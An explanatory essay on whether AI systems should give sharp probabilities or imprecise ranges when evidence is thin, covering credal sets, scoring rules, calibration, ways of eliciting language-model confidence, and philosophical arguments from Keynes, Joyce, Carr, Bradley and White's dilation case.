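# Should AI systems report sharp probabilities or imprecise credences when evidence is thin?

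## What it means to report a probability

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. People now regularly ask AI systems for probabilities, such as the chance that a drug will pass its trial or that a ceasefire will hold. Often the evidence is thin, meaning too scarce, vague or conflicting to single out one number. The system can then give one number, a range such as "20% to 60%", or one number with an account of how little evidence supports it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts, John Maynard Keynes denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value, and philosophers and statisticians have argued ever since about what to use instead of a number.

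*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) compares two coins. Suppose a forecaster knows that the first coin is fair and has no other evidence about how it will land. She knows only that the second, the "mystery coin", has a chance of heads somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone in the debate agrees that she should report a 50% probability of heads on the fair coin's next toss. There is also a reasonable argument for reporting 50% for the mystery coin. Since nothing favours one chance between 0.05 and 0.95 over another, she can treat them all as equally likely and take the average.

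The evidence about each coin favours neither heads nor tails, but the forecaster has much more of it for the fair coin. Philosophers call the direction in which evidence points its balance, and the amount of relevant evidence its weight. Keynes observed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, yet "something seems to have increased in either case", and that something is weight. Suppose each coin is tossed once and lands heads. The fair coin's probability of heads on the next toss stays at 50%, but a forecaster who began by treating all the chances for the mystery coin as equally likely should now move to 63.5%. A resilient probability would move little in response to new evidence, unlike her initial 50% for the mystery coin.

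A bettor on the fair coin faces risk, because they know the odds but not the outcome. With the mystery coin, they are ignorant of the odds as well, which economists call ambiguity.

Evidence can also fail to determine a single probability because it conflicts. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrated this in 1982 with three tennis matches. A spectator knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, has never heard of either player in the second, and has heard that one player in the third is far better, but not which one. She might give the player serving first a 50% chance of winning each match. In the third match, though, she is sure that the real odds are far from even, and she still has no better number to offer.

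### Credences and credal sets

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* introduces the idea with a shuffled pack of cards. Six of the 52 cards are red picture cards, so someone who knows only that the pack is normal and well shuffled should have a credence of 6/52 that the top card is one of them. Many philosophers think people also have credences in all sorts of claims whose probability can't be worked out by counting outcomes.

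A sharp probability, or precise credence, is a credence that is a single number. On the standard picture, all of a person's sharp probabilities form one probability function, which assigns a number to every claim and obeys the rules of probability. For instance, if exactly one of several things must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.

The rival view represents a state of belief by a set of probability functions, called a credal set. When the set contains more than one function, the credence is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee, with each function representing one member's opinions. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any function in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

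Suppose that Ames, Boyd and Cole are standing in a local election that nobody has polled, and that a forecaster's credal set has three members:

| | Ames wins | Boyd wins | Cole wins | Ames or Boyd wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second function | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Third function | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lower probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
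| Upper probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The forecaster's probability range for Ames runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The lower probability of "Ames or Boyd" is 0.4, which is 1 minus Cole's upper probability of 0.6. The lower probability of a claim always equals 1 minus the upper probability of its denial.

Every function in the credal set makes Boyd more likely to win than Ames, so the forecaster has a definite view about which of the two is ahead. The ranges alone don't show this, because they overlap between 0.3 and 0.4. A system that reports only ranges therefore loses some of the information in the credal set.

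*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines a credal set as any set of probability distributions over the possible outcomes, but many writers also require the set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to the three functions above would make the set infinite but would not change any of the lower or upper probabilities.

The natural credal set for the mystery coin contains one probability function for each chance of heads from 0.05 to 0.95, so the lower and upper probabilities of heads are 0.05 and 0.95. Defenders of imprecision hold that the evidence calls for the whole set, because a forecaster who picked any single function would be claiming more than they know. The fair coin's set contains only one function, which assigns heads a probability of 0.5.

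The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the width of the range as a measure of the weight of the evidence. If one witness testifies that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness testifies that it favours tails, the forecaster has more evidence than before but may still need a wide range.

### Scoring a forecast

Anyone who wants to train or compare forecasters needs a way to grade them. A scoring rule does this by assigning a penalty that depends only on the forecast and the outcome. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which is squared error. If the forecaster reports a probability r, the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not.

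Now take a forecaster who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and is wondering what to report. By her own lights there is a 0.6 chance of the first penalty and a 0.4 chance of the second, so she expects a penalty of

0.6 × (1 − r)² + 0.4 × r² = (r − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The squared term is zero when r is 0.6 and positive otherwise, so she expects the smallest penalty, 0.24, when she reports what she believes. Reporting 0.5 or 0.7 raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.40. The same algebra works for any other belief in place of 0.6.

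A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the best score only when she reports her true belief. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the squared distance, a forecaster who thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for reporting 1, so she does best by claiming a certainty she does not have.

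Under the Brier score, a report of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 for either coin, whether it lands heads or tails. The forecaster who knows that her coin is fair therefore gets the same score as the forecaster who knows next to nothing about hers. The second forecaster could not report her range instead, because the formula takes only one number. Scoring a credal set requires a different kind of rule, and a family of impossibility theorems limits what such rules can achieve.

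A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims she gave 70% turn out true, and likewise for her other numbers. People often confuse calibration with strict propriety, which is a property of a scoring rule rather than of a forecaster's track record. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she actually believes. Either property can be present without the other. For example, a forecaster with poor judgment may report her beliefs faithfully under a strictly proper rule and still be badly calibrated.

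A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier penalty of 0.21. A colleague who says "100%" before every wet day and "0%" before every dry one is also perfectly calibrated, but her penalty is zero. Researchers who study language models often measure calibration by expected calibration error. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, with more weight on fuller bins. Both forecasters would have an expected calibration error of zero.

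A forecaster with thin evidence may be unable to tell whether she is calibrated. For example, she might report a 50% chance of heads for each of a thousand coins she knows nothing about. She will turn out to be calibrated if the coins' chances of heads average about one half, but badly miscalibrated if the coins were made to favor heads.

### Where to find a language model's probability

So far the forecaster has been a person with beliefs to report. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes three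 places where researchers look for a model's credence, and illustrates them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

Researchers can estimate a model's credence in a claim from its next-token probabilities. They give the model the claim, ask "True or false?", and treat the probability of the token "True" as the credence, so 75% becomes 0.75. But these probabilities attach to tokens rather than to the claim, and several tokens can affirm the same claim. If the question calls for a yes or no, "sure" and "absolutely" affirm it as well as "Yes" does. Researchers can add up the probabilities of synonyms, but Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability for "Yes" and a 12% probability for "probably" into one degree of belief. The probabilities also change when the researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning.

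A second method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, researchers infer a credence of about 95%. If it names him in 40 and splits the rest between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, they infer about 40%. But the counts depend on temperature, a setting chosen by the user that concentrates probability on the likeliest answers or spreads it more evenly. If a model gives two one-token answers 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1, the same network gives them 90% and 10% at 0.5, and about 63% and 37% at 2. It seems odd that a belief should change when a user changes this setting. Keeling and Street allow that fixing the temperature at the value used in training would remove the distortion, but they still want an explanation of why the frequencies should track a belief at all.

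The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask how confident it is. The probability it states is called its verbalized confidence. Ordinary users see this number, and many commercial systems offer no access to the token probabilities. The model generates the stated figure by randomly sampling tokens, so asking again may yield a different one.

These methods often disagree. Terranova and colleagues compared them on 23 variants of openly available models, using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers, and stated percentages were the worst. The models tended to state multiples of 5, and sometimes gave less than 25% for the answer they had chosen from four options, although random guessing would be right 25% of the time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues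 in which most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token-probability confidence on the same questions.

The evidence that the signals disagree is stronger than the evidence about which is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about which is better, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even for the same answers. The models that Terranova and colleagues tested were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

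In at least one language model, stated confidence depends on an internal signal and is not just noise. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how such statements arise inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a confidence signal at the line break directly after the answer, before the model gives its rating. When they transplanted that signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. The signal also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. It is harder to say whether this signal amounts to a credence. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive.

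### What to believe and what to say

A stated range raises the same doubt more strongly. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) prompt a model for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The model might return 0.3 and 0.7. These look like the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set, but the model generates them as text, just as it generates a single percentage, and they need not describe any set of probability functions inside the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes stated uncertainty is roughly rational, and that this "cannot be fully verified".

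The ranges people report are ambiguous in a similar way. The statistician I. J. Good is usually read as holding that a person has a sharp probability in a mental "black box" but can consult it only roughly, so a range reflects poor access to a precise belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi held instead that a person may see her own state of mind perfectly well and decline to settle on a number, out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. A report of "30% to 70%" is consistent with either view. When the report comes from a language model, a third possibility is that there is no belief behind it.

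Whether AI systems should report sharp or imprecise probabilities is two questions, one about belief and one about speech. The first is whether, when evidence is thin, a system's state, so far as it has anything like credences, should be a single probability function or a set of them. The second is what the system should tell the person who asked. Answering the first does not settle the second. A system with a sharp credence of 0.5 about the mystery coin might still be obliged to tell its user that one toss would shift that credence to 63.5%. And a system whose state is best described by a set of probability functions may have to fill in a form that accepts only one number.

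## Why thin evidence might call for a set of probabilities

Defenders of credal sets hold that a forecaster with thin evidence would be wrong to have a sharp probability, even if nobody asked her to state it. Adam Elga, a philosopher who rejects this view, gave an example that both sides now use. A stranger on the street starts pulling objects out of a bag: a regular-sized tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be another tube of toothpaste?

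For the mystery coin, 50% stands out as a candidate because nothing favours heads over tails, but the bag has no such symmetry. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, observes that the evidence does not obviously favour 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21, although she argues that a sharp probability is still acceptable.

### Joyce's evidential argument

The philosopher James Joyce built the best-known argument for credal sets on cases like this, in papers from 2005 and 2010. He starts from the premise that evidence can be unspecific, either because it is scarce, as with the bag, or because it conflicts, as when a juror hears convincing cases from both the prosecution and the defence. Unspecific evidence differs from vague evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who learns that a coin's chance of heads is "about 2/3" has vague but specific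 information, while someone who learns that it lies between 2/3 and 1 has unspecific information with clear limits.

Joyce's next premise is that belief should be as definite as the evidence, and no more. Scott Sturgeon's version is that evidence and attitude "must match in character". Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, whom Carr quotes, compare a sharp believer to someone who looks at a digital clock reading 4:03 and concludes that it is 36 seconds past 4:03. She may be right, but she isn't justified in believing it. Lyon (2015) accepts the matching rule in *Vague Credence* but admits that he knows of no argument for or against it, so the case for it depends largely on intuition.

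The argument also needs the premise that sharp probabilities go beyond thin evidence. Joyce defends it by showing what else a sharp believer has to accept. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and a forecaster treats all these chances as equally likely. Her probability of heads is 50%, which sounds modest. But she must also treat every possible number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. Seventeen of those 101 numbers are below 17, so she gives "fewer than 17 heads" a probability of 17/101, or about 16.8%. A fair die lands on one with a probability of 1/6, or about 16.7%. If she can bet $100 on either, she has to prefer the bet on the coin. Joyce doubts that anybody knows enough about the coin to call the opposite choice a mistake. In his view, the forecaster is acting as if she had ruled out possibilities that her evidence leaves open.

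Joyce concludes that a person with thin evidence should keep every probability function that the evidence does not rule out. Elga quotes him in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* as saying that indefinite evidence shows up "in the spread of values across the family of all credence functions".

A simple rule is that the set of probabilities should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Mahtani explains that Joyce found this too demanding and settled for a weaker rule, which applies only when the forecaster knows nothing else relevant. Suppose she knows that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and also that it came from a bag in which every coin biased towards heads was matched by one equally biased towards tails. Joyce then allows her a sharp credence of 50%. Mahtani also points out that some supporters of credal sets, unlike Joyce, hold only that a rational person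 may have imprecise credences. They find no fault with someone who settles on 0.35 for snow in London on a distant New Year's Day.

Besides Keynes, Joyce's forerunners include Isaac Levi, who wrote in 1974 that in many situations rational people ought not to have precise probability judgments. In 1991 the statistician Peter Walley based a theory of inference on the principle that probability models should be imprecise where information is lacking. Mark Kaplan, who complained of "false precision" in 1983, argued that even someone who could carry out every calculation would fail to give the evidence its due by assigning a number to everything. If Kaplan is right, a computer's ability to store a probability to sixteen decimal places does not justify assigning one.

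### The cube factory

Bayesians model learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence. A sharp Bayesian, who thinks a single probability function is always good enough, may reply that there is a principled way to choose one when evidence is lacking. Under the principle of indifference, a forecaster gives equal probabilities to possibilities when she has no reason to favour any of them, which yields 50% for the mystery coin.

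In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case in which spreading probability evenly over the possibilities gives several different answers. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about it must estimate the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre. If she spreads her probability evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. But she is just as ignorant about the cube's face area, which is between 0 and 1 square metre, and its volume, which is between 0 and 1 cubic metre. Spreading her probability evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over the possible volumes gives 1/8.

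| Quantity she treats as evenly spread | What "side at most 1/2" amounts to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Side length | Length at most 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Face area | Area at most 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | Volume at most 1/8 | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, so they ought to have the same probability. The conflict also arises in climate science. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Each is roughly the inverse of the other, so a modeller who spreads probability evenly over one cannot spread it evenly over the other.

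Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, distinguishes the conflicting demands by the forecaster's grounds for them. The forecaster knows that a cube's side is at most 1/2 exactly when its volume is at most 1/8, so she must give both claims the same probability. But her only reason for giving equal intervals of length equal probability, or for doing the same with volume, is that she knows of no reason not to. No single probability function can meet all of these demands.

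A credal set can meet the demands based on ignorance if they apply to the set as a whole and not to each function in it. One function may favour small cubes, provided that another favours large ones just as strongly. Every function is still consistent with the geometry. Bradley admits the drawback that a forecaster with a credal set may turn down both sides of a bet, whereas a forecaster with a single probability function will always accept one side or the other, whatever the odds. The sets that Bradley favours are also almost uninformative at first. Before the forecaster has measured any cubes, her probability for "side at most 1/2" ranges from 0 to 1.

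Sharp Bayesians have several replies. Jon Williamson recommends taking the description that comes with the problem as basic, so that a forecaster who hears about random side lengths should be indifferent about side lengths. That gives one answer per description, but the answer then depends on how the question was worded. Language models already have this problem, since their probabilities shift when a researcher rewords a prompt. Franklin, in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, argues instead that starting probabilities are imprecise or carry little weight, so that disagreement about them does not matter within limits; that we can use logic to tell reasonable ones from unreasonable ones; and that in real cases people usually disagree because their background information differs. The last point seems right about real factories, where almost anybody would know something about the sizes that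 customers order. But in saying that starting probabilities are imprecise, Franklin concedes a good part of Joyce's view.

The factory puzzle is a problem only for those who want evidence to determine a single correct probability. More permissive Bayesians accept any probability function consistent with the evidence, so for them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are all acceptable and no paradox arises.

Sharp inputs can also lead to an imprecise result without any appeal to indifference. Suppose one drug has a 60% chance of passing its trial and a second has a 70% chance, and the forecaster has no idea how the two results are related. The chance that both pass could be as high as 60%, if the second drug passes whenever the first does. It can't be lower than 30%, because the two chances add up to 130%, so the outcomes must overlap by at least 30%. Multiplying the two figures gives 42%, but that assumes the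 trials are independent, and she has no evidence that they are.

### Resilience

If a sharp 50% for the fair coin and a sharp 50% for the mystery coin were the same state of mind, Joyce would have a strong case, since the evidence about the two coins is so different. Sharp Bayesians reply that the states differ in how each probability would respond to new evidence, which resilience measures.

The standard illustration uses beta distributions, a family of curves that spread probability over a coin's possible chances of heads. Two positive numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape. The probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b), and the forecaster adds 1 to a after each head and 1 to b after each tail. Beta(1,1) is flat and suits a forecaster who treats all chances from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Beta(50,50) is a narrow hump around one half and suits a forecaster with a lot of evidence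 that the coin is roughly fair.

| Heads observed in a row | Probability of heads next, from Beta(1,1) | Probability of heads next, from Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.545 |

Both forecasters start at 0.5, but a single head moves one of them to 0.667 and the other only to 0.505. (The mystery coin's figure of 63.5% was slightly lower than 0.667 because its chance of heads had to be between 0.05 and 0.95.) The whole probability function, and not just the probability for the next toss, therefore shows how much evidence each forecaster has.

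Joyce objects that giving exact values under ignorance amounts to "pulling statistical correlations out of thin air". Carr replies that a forecaster with a credence of 0.5 in heads need not believe that the chance of heads is 0.5. She may say confidently that she has no idea what the chance is and that she doubts it is 0.5. Whether she takes a definite view about the coin depends on her other beliefs, so this one credence can't settle it.

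So sharp Bayesians can represent weight of evidence, contrary to the early complaint. Bradley grants this in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry but argues that resilience cannot make sense of a common preference. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin than on the mystery coin at the same odds. Resilience gives them no reason to, because the two bets have the same expected value and the forecaster will see no further tosses before she chooses. One could change the theory so that resilient probabilities count for more in decisions, but Bradley thinks that would depart from orthodox Bayesianism as far as credal sets do. A sharp Bayesian can instead deny that the preference is rational.

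Kaplan stressed a related difference between being indifferent and being undecided. A forecaster who gives toothpaste a sharp 50% must regard a $10 bet on toothpaste as exactly as good as a $10 bet on a fair coin, so adding one cent to either bet should make her prefer it. Someone who is undecided between the two bets can remain undecided after the cent is added. That seems a natural reaction to the stranger's bag, and adding information about resilience to a sharp forecaster's 50% would not make her undecided.

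A sharp prior also fixes a credence's resilience, meaning exactly how much it resists new evidence. Beta(0.5,0.5), Beta(1,1) and Beta(2,2) all treat heads and tails alike, so each gives heads a probability of 0.5, yet one observed head moves them to 0.75, 0.667 and 0.6. A forecaster who has never seen the coin land has no evidence for choosing among them. Joyce had this in mind when he objected that precise credences commit people to "very specific inductive policies". Bradley is less concerned and suggests that how quickly someone jumps to conclusions is a matter of taste, which a Bayesian with sharp credences could accept.

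### Are the endpoints any less arbitrary?

Credal sets face the same objection that their defenders raise against sharp probabilities, which is that nothing in the evidence favours 0.44 over a nearby number. If the evidence is too unclear to pick out one number, it also seems too unclear to pick out the two endpoints of a range. Carr asks why, if the right response to the stranger's bag is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, it isn't a range from 0.2 to 0.80001.

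Carr considers three replies that a defender of imprecise credences might give. The first is that many different ranges are acceptable, but a sharp Bayesian can then say that many different numbers are acceptable, so the set loses its advantage. The second is to require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the chances are unknown. This avoids any arbitrary choice, but people almost never know the chances of anything, so nearly every uncertain belief would get the same useless range. Such wide sets can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in, a problem known as belief inertia. The third is that the true boundaries are blurred and exact endpoints are a simplification.

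Lyon bases his account on this last option. He thinks that most rational beliefs are vague because most evidence is. If an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing a blue ball has a clear range, from 0 to 0.7. If somebody says only that *about* 30 balls are black, the upper limit becomes fuzzy and no exact range is right. Lyon argues that ordinary testimony is nearly always vague in this way. He therefore treats a credal set as an imperfect model of a vague belief, not a literal description of it.

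An imperfect model may still be a good one. Lyon borrows a comparison from David Christensen, who notes that one can say where Lake Champlain lies by giving an exact latitude for each end. The lake has no exact northernmost point, yet the two latitudes describe it far better than any single latitude in between. The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that many beliefs, such as how probable it is that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, have much blurrier edges than a lake. He concluded that one might as well use a single number, which is at least simpler.

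If both a range and a number are simplified pictures of something vague, the choice between them depends on whether the added accuracy justifies the added complexity, and the answer may vary with the use. Joyce's stronger claim, that thin evidence makes any sharp probability irrational, needs more support than a comparison of models can provide. Bradley also answers the endpoint problem on practical grounds. He argues that a theory of belief should include sets of probability functions because they are useful, but can leave out sets of sets, just as someone calculating the tides has to include the moon's gravity but can leave out that of Venus.

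In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Jesse Clifton argues that almost everyone already accepts some imprecision. Clifton imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". The friend could defend the extra digits with the usual arguments for sharp probabilities, such as that leaving them out throws away information or that stopping at two digits is giving up, but few people would be persuaded. Clifton concludes that nobody should reject imprecision in principle, and that the only open question is how much each case calls for.

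Readers of the essay gave two sharp Bayesian answers. One was that exact credences describe an ideal reasoner, whom real people should approximate as best they can. The other was that 0.5 and 0.50496847 are equally precise, since each is a single number, and that the longer one sounds silly because it suggests far too much resilience. A listener who hears "0.5" might imagine that the speaker would be comfortable with anything from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas eight digits suggest a speaker who would hardly change the estimate.

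This second answer explains the friend's mistake without a credal set, and it is hard to see how the example alone could rule it out. People often round numbers without doubting that an exact value exists. Clifton's example is a stronger objection to the complaint about endpoints. If people may not use a range until they can justify its exact limits, they may not round to two decimals either, because no evidence shows exactly where useful digits end and noise begins.

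### Carr's alternative

Carr thinks that blurred boundaries lead back to sharp probabilities. To model blurred boundaries, a defender of sets has to give some members more weight than others, so that values near the middle of the range count for more than values near the edge. Joyce describes the members of a credal set as the functions that a believer takes to be compatible with her evidence, so a weight presumably measures how compatible a function seems. But a rational person already has credences about what her evidence supports, and Carr proposes that the weights are those credences. The forecaster then has one sharp probability for toothpaste and a good deal of uncertainty about whether it is the one her evidence supports, which makes the set unnecessary.

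On this view, thin evidence calls for doubt about which sharp credence is right. Carr argues that even a perfectly rational person can have such doubts. For example, she might have good evidence that she tends to be overconfident about a subject and equally good evidence that she tends to be underconfident about it. She would then have no reason to raise or lower her credence, but good reason to suspect that it is wrong.

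This gives Carr a reply to the bet on the coin and the die. A forecaster whose credences favour the coin need not think that choosing the die would be an unequivocal mistake, because she is unsure which credences are rational. Carr also denies that a sharp credence contains too much information. Someone who hears a forecaster report a credence of 0.5 in heads learns exactly how confident the forecaster is, but nothing about the coin. The forecaster already withholds judgment about heads by having a middling credence, and Carr sees no need for her to do anything more to withhold it.

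Even if the evidence fails to settle on one number, so that there is no right credence to be unsure about, Carr argues that unclear norms about what to believe do not oblige anyone to have an unclear belief. In her example, she promises to pay you £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers to a lecture, and you turn up in a pair that is a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether she owes you the money, but it does not follow that she ought to pay you in some indeterminate way, "perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near you".

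She adds that a bare range leaves out information that a sharp forecaster keeps. A range from 0.05 to 0.95 for the mystery coin includes both 0.06 and 0.5 without showing whether the forecaster considers one far more plausible than the other.

Bradley's encyclopedia entry contains a reply to proposals of this kind. If the forecaster uses her weights to average the candidate probabilities into one number and then acts on that number, she is an ordinary sharp Bayesian. She can't be undecided between two bets or have a reason to prefer the fair coin. If she instead uses the weights in a way that allows indecision, she has left orthodox theory, as she would have by adopting a credal set. Lyon also uses weights, but for him they measure how fully a function belongs to a vague state of belief, much as a shade of orange may be more or less red. He denies that they are anyone's credence that a particular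 function is correct.

Carr's proposal also doesn't help in choosing the number. She acknowledges this, arguing that if thin evidence requires doubt about which credence is rational, a theory that identified the rational one would undermine itself. This is a bigger problem for a forecaster or an AI system that has to report a number than it is for a philosopher.

Still, Carr's argument weakens Joyce's considerably. Joyce needs the rule that belief should match the evidence to apply to each credence separately, but Carr shows that a whole state of mind can reflect how poor the evidence is while every credence in it stays sharp. Her account can't reproduce real indecision, so the strength of the case for sets depends largely on whether it is ever rational to find two prospects impossible to rank.

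### Three readings of a credal set

Much of the disagreement over endpoints also depends on what the set is meant to describe. Levi held that it can describe an indeterminate belief. Lyon compares such beliefs to clouds, which have no exact mass for even perfect instruments to measure. On this reading, the endpoints should correspond to something in the believer's mind, and Carr's objection applies fully.

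The set may instead record how far somebody has got in eliciting a belief (finding out what it is). Lyon gives the example of a person who has five seconds to say how likely 1,000 tosses of a fair coin are to produce exactly 425 heads. She might say "less than 1%", though with more time she could work out the exact answer, about 3 in 10 million. Here the endpoints only mark where the questioning stopped, so they need no deeper justification. Walley thought that most credal sets were incomplete descriptions like this. But such a set does not support Joyce, since the person it describes may have a perfectly sharp credence.

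A set can also represent disagreement among experts by keeping each expert's probability function unchanged. The lowest and highest probabilities it gives an event are then the most extreme opinions on the panel. Averaging the opinions into one function can distort them. Suppose one expert gives two events a probability of 1/3 each, another gives them 2/3 each, and both consider the events independent. They put the chance of both events at 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the averaged probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. The average therefore implies a connection between the events that neither expert believes in.

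A single language model's varying answers could reflect imperfect elicitation only if some stable number lies behind them. The confidence signal that Kumaran and colleagues traced inside Gemma 3 27B is a candidate, but to count as a hidden sharp credence it would have to stay roughly constant when the same question is reworded.

If no such number exists, the model's state may be indeterminate in a modest sense. Hájek and Smithson argue that any finite agent's behaviour fits more than one probability function equally well, and Carr finds this convincing as a description, though not as a guide to what anyone should believe. Their argument applies naturally to a system whose probabilities change with the wording of the prompt. Joyce's kind of indeterminacy would also require the spread of probabilities to follow the evidence, staying narrow for a fair coin and widening for the mystery coin,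 even though both centre on 50%. If a model's answers vary equally for both coins, the variation shows only that the model is inconsistent.

Disagreement is the easiest interpretation of the set to satisfy, because a developer can run several models and include each one's probability function in the set. Repeated answers from one model are less clearly equivalent to a panel of experts. The model learned from many authors who disagreed, but its samples may not represent their opinions in any sensible proportion. Separate models may also agree because they learned from much the same text, so the range could be narrow even where the evidence is thin.

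## How sets of probabilities change with new evidence

A Bayesian with sharp probabilities learns by conditioning. When she learns that something has happened, she drops every possibility in which it did not happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The new probability of a claim is the old probability that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence. The usual rule for a credal set is to condition each probability function in the set separately, after discarding any that gave the evidence a probability of zero.

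The three functions for the local election show how this works. Suppose the forecaster learns that Cole has lost. The first function gave Ames 0.1 and "Ames or Boyd" 0.4, so it now gives Ames 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The second moves from 0.3 to 0.43 and the third from 0.4 to 0.44. The range for Ames was 0.1 to 0.4 and is now 0.25 to 0.44, which is higher and narrower, and all three functions still put Boyd ahead. (The rule covers only changes prompted by evidence, not a decision to swap a range for a number without learning anything.)

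The same rule can also widen a range whatever the forecaster learns, or leave it at 0 to 1 no matter how much evidence she gets. Most people expect evidence to narrow the range. Critics of credal sets have emphasized both results.

### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White published the best-known example of widening in 2010. Let p be a claim about which a forecaster has little evidence, such as that one obscure lake is deeper than another. A friend who knows the answer paints over both faces of a fair coin so that only he can tell heads from tails. He writes the true claim, "p" or "not p", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and the forecaster sees which message lands face up. She must then judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

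Before the toss, every function in her credal set gives heads a probability of 0.5, because she knows that the coin is fair. Each function also gives p some probability x, and these values range from 0.1 to 0.9. Under every function, the toss is independent of whether p is true.

Suppose she sees "p". Either p is true and the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.5x, or p is false and it landed tails, which has a probability of 0.5(1 − x). These add up to 0.5, so the probability of heads becomes

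0.5x / 0.5 = x.

If she sees "not p", the same calculation gives 1 − x.

| Value that the function gives p | Heads, before looking | Heads, after seeing "p" | Heads, after seeing "not p" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Range across the whole set | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

So her sharp 0.5 widens to a range from 0.1 to 0.9 whichever message she sees. This is dilation.

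White found the result absurd because the forecaster knows next to nothing about p, so she seems to learn nothing from the message about how the coin landed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the message is irrelevant only for someone who gives p a probability of exactly 0.5. A forecaster who was certain of p, for example, would conclude from seeing "p" that the coin had landed heads.

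The range for heads widens because her uncertainty about p carries over to it. Once "p" is face up, the coin has landed heads if and only if p is true, so the two claims must have the same probability. Looking at the coin has taught her nothing about p, since each function still gives it the value x. To keep heads at a sharp 0.5, one would have to make p a sharp 0.5 as well, and it would be strange if tossing a coin could settle how likely one lake is to be deeper than another.

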